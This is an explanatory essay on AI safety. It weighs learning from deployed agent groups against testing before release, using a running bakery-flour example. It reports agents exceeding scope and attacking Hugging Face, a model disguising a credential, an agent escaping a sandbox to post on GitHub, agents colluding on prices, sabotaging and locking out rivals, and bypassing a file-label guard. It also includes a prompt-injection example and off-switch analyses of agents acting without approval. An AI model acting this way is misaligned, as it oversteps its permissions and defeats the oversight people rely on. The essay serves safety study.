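The doctrine changed again within weeks. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its next model would have a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both Astra and the July incident in which the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process".

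Some of these measures interrupted the company's work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that the company now halts a process if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a security alert was false. The article also quotes the company as writing that its standards "must stay ahead" of the risks of developing and testing models internally.

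In 2023 OpenAI said that the laboratory can teach only so much and that learning continues in real use. By August 2026 it regarded the laboratory itself as dangerous. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level and required stronger safeguards "during development and before release". For the most dangerous capabilities, this comes close to the precondition view.

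OpenAI still learns from incidents and releases its models widely. Fast Company Middle East describes a new evaluation, informed by the Hugging Face incident, that tests whether a model will exceed its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". The company also learned from the incident that agents can build on one another's discoveries in ways that their operators neither anticipated nor authorised, as it wrote in *Introducing AI Futures*. Because this lesson came from an accident, it is weaker support for iterative deployment than a lesson from a planned stage would be.

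### When deployment changes the world

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give a general reason why tests and real use diverge in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. A solipsist believes that only his own mind exists. They call AI training solipsistic when it assumes that the world is independent of the agent and that deployment will resemble training, and treats other agents as patterns to predict instead of players that respond.

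Researchers usually describe an agent's task with a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R$ for what happens. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In training, $P$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. After release, people, institutions and other algorithms observe the agent and adapt to it, so that

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,a) \neq P(s' \mid s,a)$$

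Let $J_{\text{train}}$ be the expected reward in the old world and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ the expected reward in the changed one. Trivedi and colleagues call the difference the train-test-deploy gap:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

Suppose a developer sells the same buying agent to all ten bakeries. In last year's records, the mills took 10 dollars off each sack on Friday afternoons to clear unsold flour. Each bakery buys ten sacks a week, and the agent waits until Friday to buy a share $\theta$ of them. At the recorded discount, this saves $100\theta$ dollars a week, so training on the records pushes the agent to buy everything on Fridays and save 100 dollars. But when the agents wait, the mills no longer need to attract Friday buyers, so they cut the discount to $10(1-\theta)$ dollars. The real saving is $100\theta(1-\theta)$ dollars, which peaks at 25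 dollars when the agent buys half its flour on Friday and falls to zero when it buys all of it then.

Past the halfway point, every improvement by the standard of the records makes the real result worse. Trivedi and colleagues call a policy **self-undermining** where the two gradients, which are the directions of fastest improvement in training and in deployment, point against each other:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}}(\pi_\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi_\theta) < 0$$

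They explain this by splitting the effect of a change in $\theta$ into a direct part and a part that works through everyone else's response. If the bakery's agent already buys 80% of its flour on Fridays and moves one more percentage point there, it gains 20 cents at the current discount. But the mills' response costs it 80 cents on the flour it was already buying on Fridays, so it loses 60 cents overall.

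Trivedi and colleagues' proof that one-sided optimisation undermines itself does not cover "any AI" among adapting actors, as the paper claims, because it assumes that the others respond strongly and in ways that hurt the agent. If the mills instead used the predictable Friday orders to fill one large delivery van and shared the savings, the agent would do better than expected from the records.

People and institutions have long adapted to new technology. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps. Insurers that set premiums by monitoring drivers changed how people drive, and financial regulators have repeatedly revised their rules in response to algorithmic trading. Pricing agents built on language models have also settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Such adaptation can leave a whole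 group in a bad equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone. If every other bakery hoards flour, the one that stops will run short. Trivedi and colleagues measure the danger by how much welfare falls when a deployment moves a group from a better equilibrium to a worse one, and they warn that moving back may be difficult or impossible.

They reject learning safety after release, although this diagnosis may seem to support it. They object to systems that put off dealing with other actors "until deployment, when the dynamics are least tractable", and they argue that waiting for proof of systemic failure puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Before release, they want a more realistic test in which the other parties respond strategically to the agent. They also call for institutions designed alongside the agents, and for systems that leave people with real choices. They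 judge that no existing test meets all their requirements.

### Users who respond

In her conference talk *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Natasha Jaques applies the point to the language models that more than a billion people use every week. She argues that safety training treats the user as a static environment, when users change their behaviour in response to the model. A person who is refused instructions for a bomb will rephrase the request. A model trained to refuse a fixed list of requests has therefore had no practice with users who adapt.

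Jaques's main remedy is to train the model against an attacker that adapts to it. This is a form of red-teaming, or deliberate attack to find weaknesses, that uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learning systems adapt to one another. She reports large gains in safety and says the procedure can produce a "provably safe" model. Such a proof covers only the attacks and the definition of harm that it assumes, and real users may find other attacks or cause other harms. In any case, the procedure doesn't require exposing the public to an unsafe model first. Jaques also suggests that methods that adapt to users during use may help with a different problem, which is that language models distort people's writing.

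### Learning beside researchers

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, place the learning much earlier. Both work at Meta, and they oppose the goal of AI that improves itself without people. They propose **co-improvement**, in which human researchers and AI systems do AI research together and make each other more capable. Developers would build tests of how well a system collaborates on research and train it to do better on them, much as they now do for programming. Researchers and AI systems would together choose problems, design and run experiments, analyse errors, and develop safety methods and the values a system should follow. They would also turn research into products, and problems found in those products could prompt further research.

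The argument for safety is that people who take part in every step have more chances to steer the research. Weston and Foerster also argue that some present harms come from too little capability, for example when a model fails to detect an attempt to trick it into breaking its rules. A more capable AI research partner could help fix that. They expect co-improvement to be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement, but they offer no experiment to support either claim. People also need to stay good enough at research to notice when the AI is wrong. Trivedi and colleagues point out that measuring what a person and an AI system achieve together can't reveal whether the person is losing skill.

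Weston and Foerster say little about public release when they describe co-improvement. In their account, researchers do the learning, and they should start now because Weston and Foerster think full deployment would leave no time to add such work afterwards. Weston and Foerster also accept that preventing harm may sometimes require limits on openness.

### What the argument needs

Put together, the strongest argument for learning after release has five premises:

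1. Some behaviour that matters for safety appears only when agents, people and institutions respond to one another in real use.
2. Small, monitored releases reveal it while the harm is still limited.
3. Developers can turn what they find into safeguards that work on later systems.
4. Society adapts in the meantime.
5. These gains justify the harm done while learning.

OpenAI comes closest to holding all five. Trivedi and colleagues accept much of the first but reject waiting until deployment to find the answer. Jaques argues for training against opponents that learn, while Weston and Foerster argue for learning with researchers. None of them, including OpenAI, argues for public release without safeguards.

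### Could simulation teach the same lessons?

A developer might discover the problem with Friday discounts before any bakery signs up by including in its tests simulated mills that respond to the buying agents, but it needs to know how real mills respond. Suppose it guesses that they cut the discount half as sharply as they really would, to $10(1-\theta/2)$ dollars. The simulation then recommends buying everything on Friday and predicts a saving of 50 dollars. The real saving is still zero, so the test recommends the worst policy even though it includes adaptation.

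Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to expect such errors. A new system creates situations with no precedent in the data. People also react to predictions about themselves, as when an election forecast changes who votes. And the possible combinations of many actors' beliefs and strategies quickly become too numerous to calculate. These are reasons not to rely on simulation alone, but they also make it harder to learn from use, because the responses a developer observes one month may change the next.

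A simulation can still show that a danger exists even if it gets the size wrong. A developer that saw its simulated agents empty the mills would have good reason to cap their orders, even without knowing exactly how real bakers would behave. The first premise is therefore strongest where it is unclear how people and institutions will respond. It is much weaker for flaws in the agents, such as the readiness of OpenAI's model to disguise a credential, which a longer test in a secure environment could reveal.

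### Do small steps give enough warning?

OpenAI's belief in gradual progress concerns successive systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, but a group's behaviour can change abruptly with the number of agents even if the agents stay the same. Suppose the mills can supply 120 sacks a week and the ten bakeries need 100. In a trial, two bakeries use agents, a rumour reaches them, and each orders a second week's supply. Orders rise to 120, the mills fill them all, and the trial looks like a success. When all ten bakeries use the agents, the same rumour raises orders to 200, which is more than the mills can supply, and the shelves are left empty.

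The trial was safe because it was small, but its size also meant that it revealed nothing about the danger. A developer could look for the threshold by measuring the mills' spare flour as well as counting complaints, but only if it already suspected that spare flour matters. This weakness is more serious for groups of agents than for a single chatbot, whose mistakes in one conversation usually don't depend on how many other people are using it.

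### Can the lessons arrive in time?

OpenAI reports that improving its model on tests drawn from incidents made the model behave more safely in later use. This directly supports the claim that lessons carry over, although the effect is unquantified. It is uncertain how far they carry over, as the company's warning about earlier models implies. For example, a bakery's agent that learns not to hoard flour may still buy up all the delivery slots.

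Correction may also come too late. According to Trivedi and colleagues, the timing, scale and design of an early deployment can decide which arrangement a group settles into, when developers know least about the consequences. A developer can withdraw its agent more easily than it can persuade everyone else to return to their old habits. The GitHub posting is a mild example, because other entrants kept what they had learned from the page after OpenAI removed it.

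Relying on society to adapt raises a similar difficulty. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI compares AI with cars, which became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, such as seatbelts. Trivedi and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They argue that liability after accidents was not enough, and that making cars safer took decades of intervention in their design. Both accounts can be true, but decades are a long time to wait for safety measures when developers can update an agent within days.

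OpenAI partly concedes the point in *AI progress and recommendations*, which considers a future in which superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, spreads at unprecedented speed. If society can't adapt in the "normal way", it says, ordinary regulation probably won't achieve much either, and developers will need to work closely with several governments. The argument that society can adapt after release is therefore weakest if superintelligence spreads this fast, which is also when a mistake would matter most.

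Adaptation can also make people worse at catching errors. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who train with an AI system's annotations and gradually lose the ability to spot the errors it misses. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why a lack of complaints isn't enough to show that a society has learned to live safely with a technology.

### Who learns, and who is harmed?

A developer that releases an agent collects the records, and its customers get the improved version. The school cook who can't buy flour doesn't appear in the records or the customer surveys. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that iterative deployment had drawn people into the debate by giving them firsthand experience of its tools, but the cook has no such experience and knows only that her supplier has run out of flour.

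When many agents interact, even a conscientious developer may not see enough to explain a failure. If agents ordering flour for different bakeries contribute to a shortage, each bakery's software supplier knows what its own agents ordered and the mills know what they sold, but none of them can reconstruct the shortage alone. A lesson that one company keeps to itself also does nothing to restrain its competitors' agents.

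OpenAI published its July account partly to help other developers prepare for similar problems, which answers some of this objection. A fuller answer would need a way for outsiders to report harm, someone with access to several companies' records, and money to compensate people harmed while developers were learning. Without these, a developer can truthfully report that its agents become safer for its customers with every release, even if the school kitchen runs out of flour more often.

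## Positions in between: sandboxes, staged release and rules for agent groups

Many researchers accept part of each argument. They would release groups of agents gradually, with some protections in place from the start and others that developers work out as they go. The initial protection might be a boundary around the agents, a limit on what each one can do, or rules that they all have to follow.

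### Markets with a boundary

A **sandbox economy** is a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call its boundary permeable to the extent that events inside and outside can affect each other. If the ten bakeries' agents bought imaginary flour from simulated mills, their economy would be nearly sealed. If they placed real orders without restriction, it would be fully permeable, and the agents would be taking part in the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect permeable sandbox economies to arise by accident, because each company decides for itself whether to connect its agents and none can close the boundary alone. They suggest that agents for high-risk sectors may first have to pass tests in a sealed sandbox, while agents for low-risk sectors may not need to.

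Tomašev, Franklin and several of the same colleagues turned the idea into a safety plan in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents that delegate work to one another, and that people may not notice right away. Tests of single models would miss it. Their plan has four layers, each with a part that must exist before agents trade and a part that people can adjust later.

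| Layer | In place before agents trade | Adjusted in use |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | An identity tied to a legal owner, controlled channels to the outside, automatic halts | Fees, and which channels to open |
| Safety of each agent | Certified resistance to attack, a working shutdown, a local sandbox | New certificates as tests improve |
| Monitoring | Risk indicators, independent human overseers | Indicators and alarm thresholds |
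| Regulation | Rules on liability, insurance | Premiums that follow the assessed risk |

In the flour market, a sudden doubling of orders would trigger a circuit breaker. It would first slow every agent's ordering, and if orders kept climbing, it would pause the market until someone had explained the surge. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact trigger secret, since agents might otherwise learn to stay just below it. Agents would also have to deposit money before taking on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to an insurance pool or to whoever was harmed.

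This is more than the school cook gets now, but it wouldn't help her in the run on flour, where no agent was malicious or plainly negligent. A fee on reserve orders would help her more. The plan includes charges for costs that agents impose on others, though someone has to estimate those costs first.

The plan's strength depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten and the misses are independent, one event in 10,000 gets past them all. If they all miss the same events, one in ten gets through. Tomašev and colleagues state this condition but offer no evidence that real layers would meet it, and acknowledge that many of the measures still need development. The market also needs an operator to keep the register of identities and control the halt, and anyone who captured those controls could turn them against the market. No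 such operator exists in the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe.

### Agents with narrow powers

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes limiting the agents themselves. A **bounded agent** has deliberate limits on its information, computing power, authority or tools. A **bounded multi-agent system** combines such agents through explicit interfaces, which fix what information may pass between them, what each may do, and which checks come first.

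Serious harm often requires several abilities at once. Suppose one agent reads a bakery's accounts, browses mills' websites and sends email. A criminal could hide an instruction on a web page telling the agent to email him the accounts. The bakery could instead split the work among three agents. The first reads the accounts and passes on only the number of sacks of flour to buy. The second browses inside a sandbox. The third sends messages, but only after a checker approves them. The hidden instruction then has no direct path to the accounts, and the bakery can log or block whatever passes between the agents.

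Each check also becomes simpler, because a checker may only have to confirm that an order matches the bakery's stock. But Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the agents doesn't by itself solve the problem of non-compositional safety.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that even two agents, each safe alone, can be dangerous together. In its example, one agent never tries to run a program, and the other stops at once when it is alone. Once they can exchange messages, the pair runs a dangerous program. The paper also shows that, in one restricted setting, watching a group of $n$ agents for $N^n$ steps would settle whether it is safe. Even if $N$ were only 1,000, ten agents would require $10^{30}$ steps.

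A developer who follows this proposal has to settle the division of labour, the permissions and the logging before release, without a general proof that they are enough. The developer can then use what is learned in real use to improve the design. For instance, if a general model discovers a procedure that works, the developer can build it into a narrower agent that is easier to test.

The approach suits a system that one organisation designs from end to end. It doesn't limit the combined effect of systems run by separate organisations. If ten bakeries each ran a well-bounded system, their combined orders would still use up the mills' flour. The Cosmos Institute's *Of Swarms and Sand Gods*, which makes a similar case, points out that bounds also don't remove the need for well-behaved models. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may overlook the same mistakes.

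### Rules that agents share

The bakeries' agents would need a common rule to prevent the run on flour. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make the general case for such rules in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They describe shared databases, code and computing power as artificial commons, which agents can overuse even when each agent is well aligned. They want researchers to evaluate the "model-in-institution", meaning a model together with the rules, penalties and means of repair around it. They also want penalties to be proportionate and reversible.

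They propose tests across different resources, groups and kinds of enforcement, and say they don't yet have all the answers. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) offers seven design principles but likewise calls for experiments that compare institutions, with people keeping authority over goals and acceptable risks. On this approach, a group of agents should have an institution before release, and the people responsible should expect to revise it.

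Two experiments suggest what such an institution needs. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) let pairs of language-model agents run rival firms that repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. Without rules, the agents colluded severely in 50% of 90 runs, typically by dividing the market between them. A written ban on collusion did not reliably reduce it. When the researchers published a list of violations, penalties and ways to regain good standing, and had software apply it to the market results, severe collusion fell to 5.6%.

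Written rules did much better in Abdullah X's *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026). An agent held a confidential file that it could send to an outside specialist only with approval or after authorised removal of the sensitive content. A detailed written rule led to no violations in 384 trials. A software guard that checked the file's current label let through 22 violations, because an agent could change the label and then send the file. A guard that checked the original permission let through none. It blocked attempts in 51 trials, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the job properly.

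The results may differ because agents in the second experiment gave up little by obeying. An agent that asked for approval still earned 9 points, against 10 for breaking the rule, while a firm that obeyed the ban on collusion gave up the profits of a divided market. The second experiment also involved less interaction than its title suggests, since only one agent made decisions. Still, anyone could see the label loophole by reading the guard's design, but it took a trial to find out which models would use it. A single model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 violations.

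### A harness for dealing with strangers

Agents also need rules for talking to one another. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked agents to arrange meetings between a professor and her students or teaching assistants. Each agent could see only its own person's calendar. When all the agents ran on GPT-5.4 and held separate conversations, they scheduled a group meeting in 50% of runs with one teaching assistant and 20% with seven. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the professor's agent, the success rate with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90% when each agent could see all its own conversations together. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but this last improvement is large, and it came from changing the software around the models.

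The results were worse when an adversary was involved. In one test, the adversary had several students' agents each ask when the professor was free on a single weekday. Each question looked harmless, but together the answers could reveal her whole week. Her agent disclosed her availability and named her appointments in every run.

Chugh and colleagues propose a **social harness**, a layer of software that manages an agent's dealings with other people's agents. It has five parts:

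1. Identities that nobody can forge, so that a mill knows whose agent is ordering.
2. Reliable messages that reach everyone in the same order.
3. A personal firewall that checks incoming and outgoing messages.
4. Shared rules for the task, such as who may speak next and how many people must agree.
5. Institutions that keep signed records, investigate misconduct and impose consequences.

The first two prevent some failures outright, and the next two help an agent notice a bad message in time. The fifth works afterward, because an agent often can't tell that it has heard a lie until the facts come out. A group would need at least the identities, the firewall and the records from the start, since nobody can reconstruct an unrecorded conversation. It could refine its rules through use. The proposal doesn't specify who writes those rules or what the penalties should be, and the experiments don't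 test all five parts together. Making agents take turns would also slow them down, which matters because people use agents largely for their speed.

### A contract that runs with the agent

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that the software around a model should enforce safety while the agent works. A **runtime contract** has a preventive part, which blocks dangerous actions, and an evidential part, which requires the agent to supply proof before a task counts as finished. For example, a bakery's agent couldn't report that flour had arrived until the software found the delivery in the warehouse records.

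The proof has to come from a check that doesn't rely on the model's word. The software records each event $e_i$ with a short code $h_i$, which it calculates from the event and the code before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If anyone alters an early entry, the later codes no longer match, so the tampering is visible. The codes can't correct a warehouse record that was false when it was entered.

Ng and colleagues reviewed 52 public incidents and judged that working controls of this kind would have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. But they support the idea and were judging in hindsight, when it is easier to design a filter for a failure. Their review of 12 agent systems is more reliable. Eleven recorded the output of the agent's tools, but only two required evidence before accepting work as complete, and one of those was a test environment. Developers already collect much of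 the necessary evidence but mostly leave users to check it.

Before release, a developer would need the permissions, the log and a definition of acceptable proof for each task. After release, the developer could add checks as incidents revealed gaps, which is quicker than retraining a model. But *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a monitor evaluates only the run it observes, and that someone also has to measure the monitor's reliability.

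Stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that an agent under contract stays safe at every moment if the contract describes the world correctly and obeying it is enough to keep the world safe. The proof would not cover an agent that obeyed a limit on purchases but relied on an outdated figure for the mills' stock.

This idea is hardest to apply to groups of agents. Ng and colleagues show that separate monitors are easy to combine when no two of them watch the same events. When they share events, the work of verifying the combination can grow exponentially, and agents in one market share events constantly. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a monitor on the network connection to the model's provider needs further information to tell which of several agents took an action. And if each bakery's contract covers only its own purchases,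 all ten agents can submit perfect evidence of prompt, correctly priced deliveries in a week when the school gets no flour. To catch that, someone would have to write a contract for the market as well.

### A staged release in numbers

Some governments already advise their own agencies to begin small. Digital NSW, in the Australian state of New South Wales, recommends starting in an internal, low-risk environment, with read-only access and few connected systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* favours narrow internal tasks in which public servants authorise any consequential action. The Australian Government's standard calls for kill switches and a way to return to the last known safe state. These measures restrict what agents may do. A developer can also restrict how many there are, and estimate the expected harm at each stage as

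$$\text{expected harm} = \text{agents} \times \text{days} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{harm per failure}$$

As an illustration, suppose that purchasing agents fail once in 10,000 agent-days, each failure costs 200 dollars, and every stage lasts 30 days.

| Agents | Agent-days | Expected failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,500 | 0.15 | $30 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 3 | $600 |
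| 50,000 | 1,500,000 | 150 | $30,000 |

The developer doesn't know the failure rate in advance, and the 50-agent pilot probably won't reveal it, since there is an 86% chance that the pilot ends without a failure. By a standard rule of thumb, $n$ trials without a failure give about 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$. After 1,500 agent-days without a failure, the rate could therefore still be 1 in 500, twenty times the true figure. At that rate, 1,000 agents would cause 12,000 dollars of harm in a month, and 50,000 agents would cause 600,000.

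Suppose the developer and the town have agreed to risk no more than 15,000 dollars in any stage. After the clean pilot, the developer can go to 1,000 agents, but not straight to 50,000. If the second stage produces the expected three failures, the developer can conclude with the same confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,900, which would allow roughly 9,700 agents in the third stage. To go further, it would have to collect more evidence or reduce the cost of each failure, for instance by capping the size of an order. It could also fix whatever caused the three failures, but the old record would be somewhat weaker evidence about the repaired agent. If the developer counts only its customers' complaints, it will underestimate the failure rate at every stage.

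### What fifty agents can't show

The formula assumes that each agent fails at the same rate no matter how many others are running. If that were true, only the total number of agent-days would matter, and we would learn as much from 50 agents running for 600 days as from 1,000 agents running for 30.

This equivalence fails when agents interact. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500, so a twentyfold increase in agents brings about 408 times as many pairs. A failure between two agents can occur in the pilot, although it will be much rarer there. But like the trial with two bakeries, a pilot of 50 can't reveal a failure that requires 1,000 agents to interact at once, however long the pilot runs.

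Suppose that once 1,000 agents share a market, there is a 1% chance each day that their orders jam it, at a cost of 500,000 dollars. The expected harm from a jam is zero in the pilot, but 30 × 0.01 × 500,000 = 150,000 dollars in the second stage, compared with the 600 dollars in the table. There is also a 74% chance that the second stage ends without a jam, so the developer might expand again without knowing about the danger.

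Experiments with language models give some reason to worry about group size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that outcomes in a simple coordination game changed non-linearly as groups grew, and that the pattern depended on the model. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) is more encouraging for staged release. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the same type of curve described how an agent's choice depended on the group's current opinion, although the majority's influence tended to be as strong or slightly stronger in larger groups. A pilot can therefore give some warning if the developer measures how strongly agents influence one another as well as how often they fail.

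Smaller steps help too. If the developer doubles the number of agents at each stage, it will have at most 2,000 agents in the market when it passes the threshold, rather than 50,000. It could also run the pilot in a small town where 50 agents do all the buying. This would reveal failures that depend on the agents' share of a market, but not those that depend on their absolute number.

### How far to open the sandbox

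A closed sandbox could hold 50,000 agents and let them jam an imaginary market every day without harming anyone, but its simulated mills might not respond as real ones do. Tomašev and colleagues say that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless as an economy, because an agent market has economic value only if it can affect the real world. Each channel through which it does so might also let harm out, a conflict they call the leakage problem in *Distributional AGI Safety*.

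A developer can let outside information into a sandbox with little danger, for example by feeding the agents live flour prices while blocking all their orders. The developer would then see how the agents respond to real prices. But because no orders go out, the test couldn't show how the outside world reacts to the agents' actions, which is what supporters of learning after release most want to know.

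To see that, the developer has to let some orders out of the sandbox. Suppose the agents may buy up to 5 of the mills' 100 sacks a week. If they go wrong, other customers lose at most 5 sacks, but the mills are unlikely to change their discounts or delivery routes for so little business. If the limit is 40 sacks, the mills will probably respond, but a false rumour among the agents could leave other customers 40 sacks short. The developer may therefore learn the most from a limit that those customers have good reason to refuse.

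Human approval can reduce the risk when there are few agents. If each agent takes 20 actions a day with outside effects and each approval takes a minute, 50 agents keep about two people busy full time. A thousand agents would need about 42 people, and 50,000 would need more than 2,000. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers. Automatic controls can take over some of the work, but *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that central controls can reduce the agents' autonomy and ability to work in parallel, and may create a single point of failure.

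A sandbox may also be more open than its designer believes, as OpenAI learned when its long-running model found a way to post on GitHub. A cautious developer would therefore open one channel to the outside at a time, starting where outsiders could recover from the worst result. The developer could allow small, refundable flour orders first, and access to customers' private records much later, if at all.

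## Can tests before release predict how groups of agents behave?

A developer who opens a sandbox one channel at a time must judge at each step whether the last test justifies opening the next. Under the precondition view, the whole decision to release depends on such judgements. The tests must therefore be predictive, meaning that systems that pass cause less harm in use than systems that fail.

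Suppose that one in ten groups of purchasing agents would do serious harm after release, and that a test stops 80% of the harmful groups and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 groups, 20 harmful and 720 harmless ones pass, so a group that has passed has a 2.7% chance of being harmful. Now suppose the harm comes entirely from how agents respond to one another, but the developer tests each agent alone. Harmful groups then do no worse on the test than harmless ones. If 80% of both kinds pass, the developer holds back 180 harmless groups, and a group that has passed still has a 10% chance of being harmful, the same as before the test.

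Agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so this second case is a real possibility. Testing the agents together addresses this only if the test group behaves like the group that people will later use.

### Agents that wait alone but not together

An agent is **corrigible** if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled an agent that can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether the person wants the action, it has reason to wait, because a sensible person will allow a good action and stop a bad one.

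Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether this still holds when there are two agents. In their model, an agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how erratically the person decides. They prove that a single agent waits whenever

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

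Above this limit, the agent is confident enough to act without asking, and below the negative of this limit, it switches itself off. If $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the limit is 0.5.

In the paper's example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and a manager who can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent waits for the manager if the other is switched off, and so passes when tested alone. But if both campaigns run, they split one budget 40 to 60, and their joint value is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the two campaigns alone.

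Suppose the second agent launches its campaign. By launching too, the first agent adds

$$z = (0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4(u_1 - u_2)$$

It expects this to be worth 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. The variance of $z$ is 0.32, so the limit for waiting is now only 0.16, and the first agent launches without asking. If it waited, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent reasons the same way. The only pure Nash equilibrium, a set of definite choices in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice, is for both to launch without approval.

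In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. Each agent gets 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, so the pair could wait in every test and then both act after release if something led each to expect the other to act.

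Corrigibility does carry over when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents. If the two campaigns had separate budgets and customers, testing the agents one at a time would be enough. The paper calls this case "knife-edge" because even a small departure from a sum can break the guarantee. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign will, once the other acts, expect 0.55 and stop waiting. But an agent that expected only 0.1 would still wait, so a developer who knows how strongly the agents' actions interact could require a safety margin.

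The theory covers two agents that choose at the same time, cannot talk and do not learn. It also assumes that an agent can choose to override the manager's off switch. A harness that holds every launch until the manager approves it would remove that choice. The result is a good reason to test agents together and to enforce approval in software, but it gives no estimate of how often real agents would act without approval.

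### Conflict, collusion and congestion

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on groups of its own Claude models. In one, three copies of the same model shared access to a piece of software. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 of these episodes per model and watched each for four hours.

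With every model tested, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. But with Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or were never settled.

The stronger models reached truces more often, but Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before making peace. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster. A test that recorded only how each episode ended would miss the damage done before then. A test of one agent would probably have missed the conflict, since each instruction was an ordinary programming task.

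A second experiment put between three and eight agents in a market where they all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents watched a public board of listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. A developer who had tested only the version with a private channel might have believed that closing it would prevent collusion.

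In a third experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. The bakeries' run on flour works the same way, with each agent asking more insistently because the others do. The request figures come from a single run, and Anthropic doesn't report how many markets ended in collusion. These two experiments therefore show what can happen, but not how often, which a developer would need to know to make a forecast.

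### When the group does worse than its members

The clearest numerical comparison between an agent alone and the same model in a group comes from an Anthropic test of decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy. Anthropic divided the relevant facts among four agents. The facts given to all four favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was given to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. Anyone who saw only the solo results would have expected the groups to be nearly perfect.

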